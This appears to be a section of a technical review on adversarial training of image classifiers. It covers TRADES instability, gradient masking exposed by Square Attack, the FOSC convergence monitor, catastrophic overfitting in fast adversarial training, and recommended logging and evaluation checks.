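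Square Attack was by far the strongest single attack on the unstable network, though it had been much less useful on SENSE, Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation. The shape of the loss surface probably explains the difference. Li and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found a rugged surface for the unstable run. The gradient there points up the nearest bump, which may not lead to a successful attack. Square Attack compares losses at points that are far apart, so small bumps hardly affect it. With imbalanced gradients, the surface can be smooth but slope in the wrong direction, which hinders Square Attack too.

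RayS should also expose the unstable run, since it ignores the loss altogether, but Li and colleagues didn't run a hard-label attack.

### How often TRADES goes wrong

Li and colleagues trained ten networks on CIFAR-100 for each combination of settings. They counted a run as unstable if its accuracy was at least eight percentage points higher under 10-step PGD than under Square Attack. The settings include β, the weight of the robustness term in the TRADES objective; the batch size, which is the number of images per weight update; and the learning rate, which sets how large each update is.

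| Batch size and learning rate | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128, rate 0.01 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 128, rate 0.05 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 128, rate 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 256, rate 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 512, rate 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Instability was rarer on CIFAR-10, where it affected one of six runs at β = 1 and none at β = 3 or 6. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it affected two of three runs at β = 1 and all three at β = 3.

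Lowering the learning rate during training, as most recipes do, didn't prevent the problem at β = 1. All three such runs on CIFAR-100 were unstable, with an average accuracy of 28.80% under PGD and 4.82% under AutoAttack.

With adversarial weight perturbation, a technique meant to smooth the loss surface, all ten TRADES runs at β = 3 and batch size 256 were unstable, up from seven without it. Their PGD accuracy averaged 31.80%, against 24.40% for regular TRADES runs, but their AutoAttack accuracy was about four points lower. Evaluating with PGD alone could therefore have made the combination look like a gain of about seven points.

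A row of sound runs is weaker evidence than it looks. If n independent runs are all sound, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

That is 95% after one run, 63% after three and 26% after ten. Even the settings with no unstable runs in ten could therefore fail in up to about a quarter of runs.

### What seems to cause it

The training attack in TRADES searches for the image that changes the network's output most, and training then shrinks that change. The change can shrink because the network becomes robust or because its loss surface becomes so rugged that the attack no longer finds large changes. Li and colleagues think the second happens in the unstable runs.

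They followed one unstable run closely. In the epoch when the instability began, the gradient of the robustness term with respect to the weights spiked in several batches, while the gradient of the ordinary classification term stayed steady. The network also began to classify attacked training images almost as well as clean ones. In some epochs it classified them better, so the attack had clearly stopped working.

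The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues changed only the training attack. When they replaced it with ordinary PGD, which pushes the output away from the correct label, the overestimation almost disappeared. Accuracy was 24.22% under PGD and 19.98% under AutoAttack, about the same as in regular runs, but clean accuracy fell by about three percentage points.

This doesn't explain why instability was most common when the robustness term had the lowest weight. If that term causes the instability, one might expect more weight to make the problem worse.

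Some runs recovered without intervention, which Li and colleagues call self-healing. In one run, clean training accuracy dipped slightly at epoch 142, and the signs of a rugged surface vanished in the same epoch. The researchers think a difficult batch caused an unusually large weight update, which moved the network out of the rugged region.

### The first-order stationary condition

PGD accuracy barely changed when the unstable run went wrong, so Li and colleagues needed another way to notice it. They used the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC, which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, introduced to measure how close an attack has come to a peak of the loss. For an attacked image x′, it is

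$$c(x')=\max_{u\in B(x)}\langle u-x',\nabla_x L(x',y)\rangle=\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x',y)\|_1-\langle x'-x,\nabla_x L(x',y)\rangle .$$

Here u ranges over all the permitted images. Writing g for the gradient at x′ and δ for the change x′ − x turns this into a sum over pixel values:

$$c(x')=\sum_i |g_i|\,\big(\varepsilon-\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\delta_i\big).$$

Each pixel value contributes to FOSC its slope multiplied by the distance it could still move uphill. With ε = 8/255, a value that the attack has raised by 8 levels contributes nothing if the loss still rises in that direction. If the slope has reversed, the value could move 16 levels the other way, so it contributes a lot. On a rugged loss surface, slopes keep reversing from one step to the next, which makes FOSC high.

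Wang and colleagues found that adversarial examples with lower FOSC had higher losses and fooled a CIFAR-10 network more often. In the unstable TRADES run, at epoch 102, FOSC rose sharply and the gradient signs at different steps of the attack became less alike.

A low FOSC does not show that a model is robust. FOSC is zero when the attack has reached the perturbation limit in every uphill direction, but also when the gradient has vanished, so the level-set model's rounding problem would look like perfect convergence. FOSC would probably also look normal on models with imbalanced gradients, where PGD converges smoothly. Because FOSC grows in proportion to the gradient, a threshold that suits one network or loss may not suit another.

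### Adding noise when the monitor rises

The recoveries suggested a remedy. Li and colleagues measured FOSC on held-out images after every epoch. Whenever it exceeded a preset threshold, they added Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch, about 5% of that epoch, to provoke a large weight update. They also refused to select any checkpoint whose FOSC was above the threshold. They reran the seeds that had been unstable, with these average results:

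| Runs | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.42% | 24.40% | 20.09% |
| Unstable | 54.24% | 27.63% | 12.92% |
| Unstable seeds with the remedy | 52.90% | 24.50% | 19.99% |

The remedy restored robustness to the level of a regular run and lowered clean accuracy by about half a point. In the plotted run, FOSC returned to normal within an epoch of the noise. We can't tell from the averages how much of the improvement came from the noise, because refusing the bad checkpoints would also have helped.

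### Catastrophic overfitting, the older relative

Adversarial training with a one-step attack takes much less computation than training with PGD, but the network can suddenly lose its robustness. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. Their FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 85.18% of clean images correctly but none under a 50-step PGD attack.

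*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports such a collapse around epoch 23, when accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% and accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The network had learned to resist only FGSM, the attack it was trained on. As in the unstable TRADES runs, the training attack stopped producing useful examples. The network was then in effect training on clean images, which usually makes a network more accurate on them.

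Wong and colleagues detected the collapse by running a 5-step PGD attack on one batch of training images at the end of each epoch. Stopping training at the first sudden drop in accuracy left their network with 38.86% accuracy under PGD instead of zero. They also found that starting FGSM from a random point prevented the collapse at 8/255, which they attributed to more varied training examples.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion disproved that explanation. A random start also makes the average perturbation smaller, and shrinking the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255 without a random start worked about as well (45.35% accuracy under PGD, against 45.60% with random starts). Even with random starts, accuracy fell to zero again at a limit of 10/255. They traced the collapse to the loss surface, which stops being nearly linear within the limit, so a single step along the gradient no longer leads to a high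 loss.

Chance also plays a large part in whether a run collapses. *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2024) tested five one-step methods ten times each on CIFAR-100. Two methods collapsed in all ten runs, one in nine, one in six, and the paper's own method in none.

PGD exposes the classic form of the collapse at once, but some collapsed networks also resist PGD. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained networks with about twenty methods, using three seeds for each. The accuracy of one method, ELLE, on CIFAR-10 averaged 47.19% under 50-step PGD and 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points under AutoAttack. These averages and spreads are consistent with two sound runs that scored about 47% under AutoAttack and a third that scored about 3%. The third run would have scored about 47% under 10-step PGD and 37% under 50-step PGD.

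By contrast, the gap for another method, SSAT, doesn't seem to depend on the seed. Its accuracy averaged 51.46% under 50-step PGD and 38.33% under AutoAttack, with little variation between runs. AutoAttack revealed an overestimate that repeating the training would not have revealed.

### Explanations and remedies from 2025 and 2026

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attribute the collapse to the training attack's fixed step size. One collapsed network had high accuracy against FGSM steps of 6 levels but much lower accuracy against steps of 2, so it had learned to resist only certain sizes of change. Their method adjusts the step size to the curvature of the loss, and it avoided collapse across the data sets and networks they tested.

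In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) link catastrophic overfitting to gradients concentrated in a few pixel values. FGSM changes every pixel value by the same amount, even where the gradient is almost zero. Mehouachi and Jabari replace this L-infinity step with one that depends more on the size of each gradient component when the gradient is concentrated.

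*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular answer. In their account, the change FGSM makes to an image carries a pattern that reveals the correct class, and the network learns to recognise it. Retraining on clean images helped only briefly, while penalising unusually large or small weights kept training stable. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features that several classes share.

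These accounts are compatible, and some may describe effects of the collapse more than its cause. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, asks why training doesn't correct the problem. Within 100 batches, a network's accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A network using a running average of the weights over recent batches kept an accuracy of 44% to 46% under PGD throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about three quarters of the robustness. The training loss therefore did almost nothing to push the weights back.

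To remedy this, Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. Two of four runs of Pan's training method collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack without the reset. None of the four runs with the reset collapsed, and they averaged 50.45%.

The comparison overstates the remedy's effect, because the reset happened in only one of the four runs. Another seed collapsed without the safeguard but stayed sound with it, even though the safeguard never triggered. Pan notes that adding measurements to the code can shift the random numbers and change which seeds collapse, so the same seed may give a different outcome after a small change to the program. The evidence for resetting is stronger in the run where it happened, since a reset at a fixed epoch also rescued that seed. It did not rescue plain FGSM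 training, where the average weights drift as well.

Monitoring during training can miss a collapse, as it did for one of Pan's networks. The network kept 59.2% accuracy under 10-step PGD on held-out images until the end of training, and the direction of its training attack still agreed well with PGD's. On the test set, its accuracy was 25.6% under 50-step PGD and 7.57% under AutoAttack. Pan concludes that the network had memorised the held-out data's distribution. A simpler possible explanation is that ten steps were too few, as they apparently were for ELLE.

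### What to log and when to run a query attack

Four records cover most of the failures above:

- **Accuracy on clean and attacked training images.** The training loop already computes most of this. If accuracy under the training attack suddenly approaches or passes clean accuracy, the attack has probably stopped working.
- **Accuracy on fixed held-out images under 10-step and 50-step PGD.** A growing gap between them is a warning. Very short attacks are unsafe, since a 3-step attack on Pan's collapsing network showed accuracy rising to 86%.
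- **FOSC or the agreement between gradients.** FOSC needs only the gradients from the PGD check. For one-step training, Teymourian and colleagues use the cosine between the gradient that creates the attacked image and the gradient at that image, which costs almost nothing extra.
- **The seed and a checkpoint from every epoch.** The evaluator can then return to a sound checkpoint if the chosen one fails.

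Checking once per epoch is often enough for TRADES, where the instability can last for many epochs, but it is too infrequent to predict a collapse in one-step training. In Pan's runs, the training attack's agreement with PGD declined over 200 to 300 batches, less than one epoch, before robustness fell. In an example from Teymourian and colleagues, the warning came only about 50 batches before the collapse. Measuring every 25 to 50 batches would catch both warnings. The monitoring code should have its own random number generator so that it doesn't alter the training run.

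An evaluator should run a query attack on the selected checkpoint of every training run, and also whenever one of these records changes abruptly. Square Attack is a good first choice for TRADES and its variants. For a new training objective, the evaluator should run RayS after Square Attack, because Square Attack can fail in the same cases as PGD.

A small sample is enough for this check. On 200 images, a 16-point gap between PGD and Square Attack, like the one in the unstable TRADES run, has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points. At 5,000 queries per image, the check runs the network a million times, which takes no more compute than about one epoch of 10-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10. If the query attack breaks many images that PGD missed, the evaluator should test earlier checkpoints the same way before choosing a replacement.
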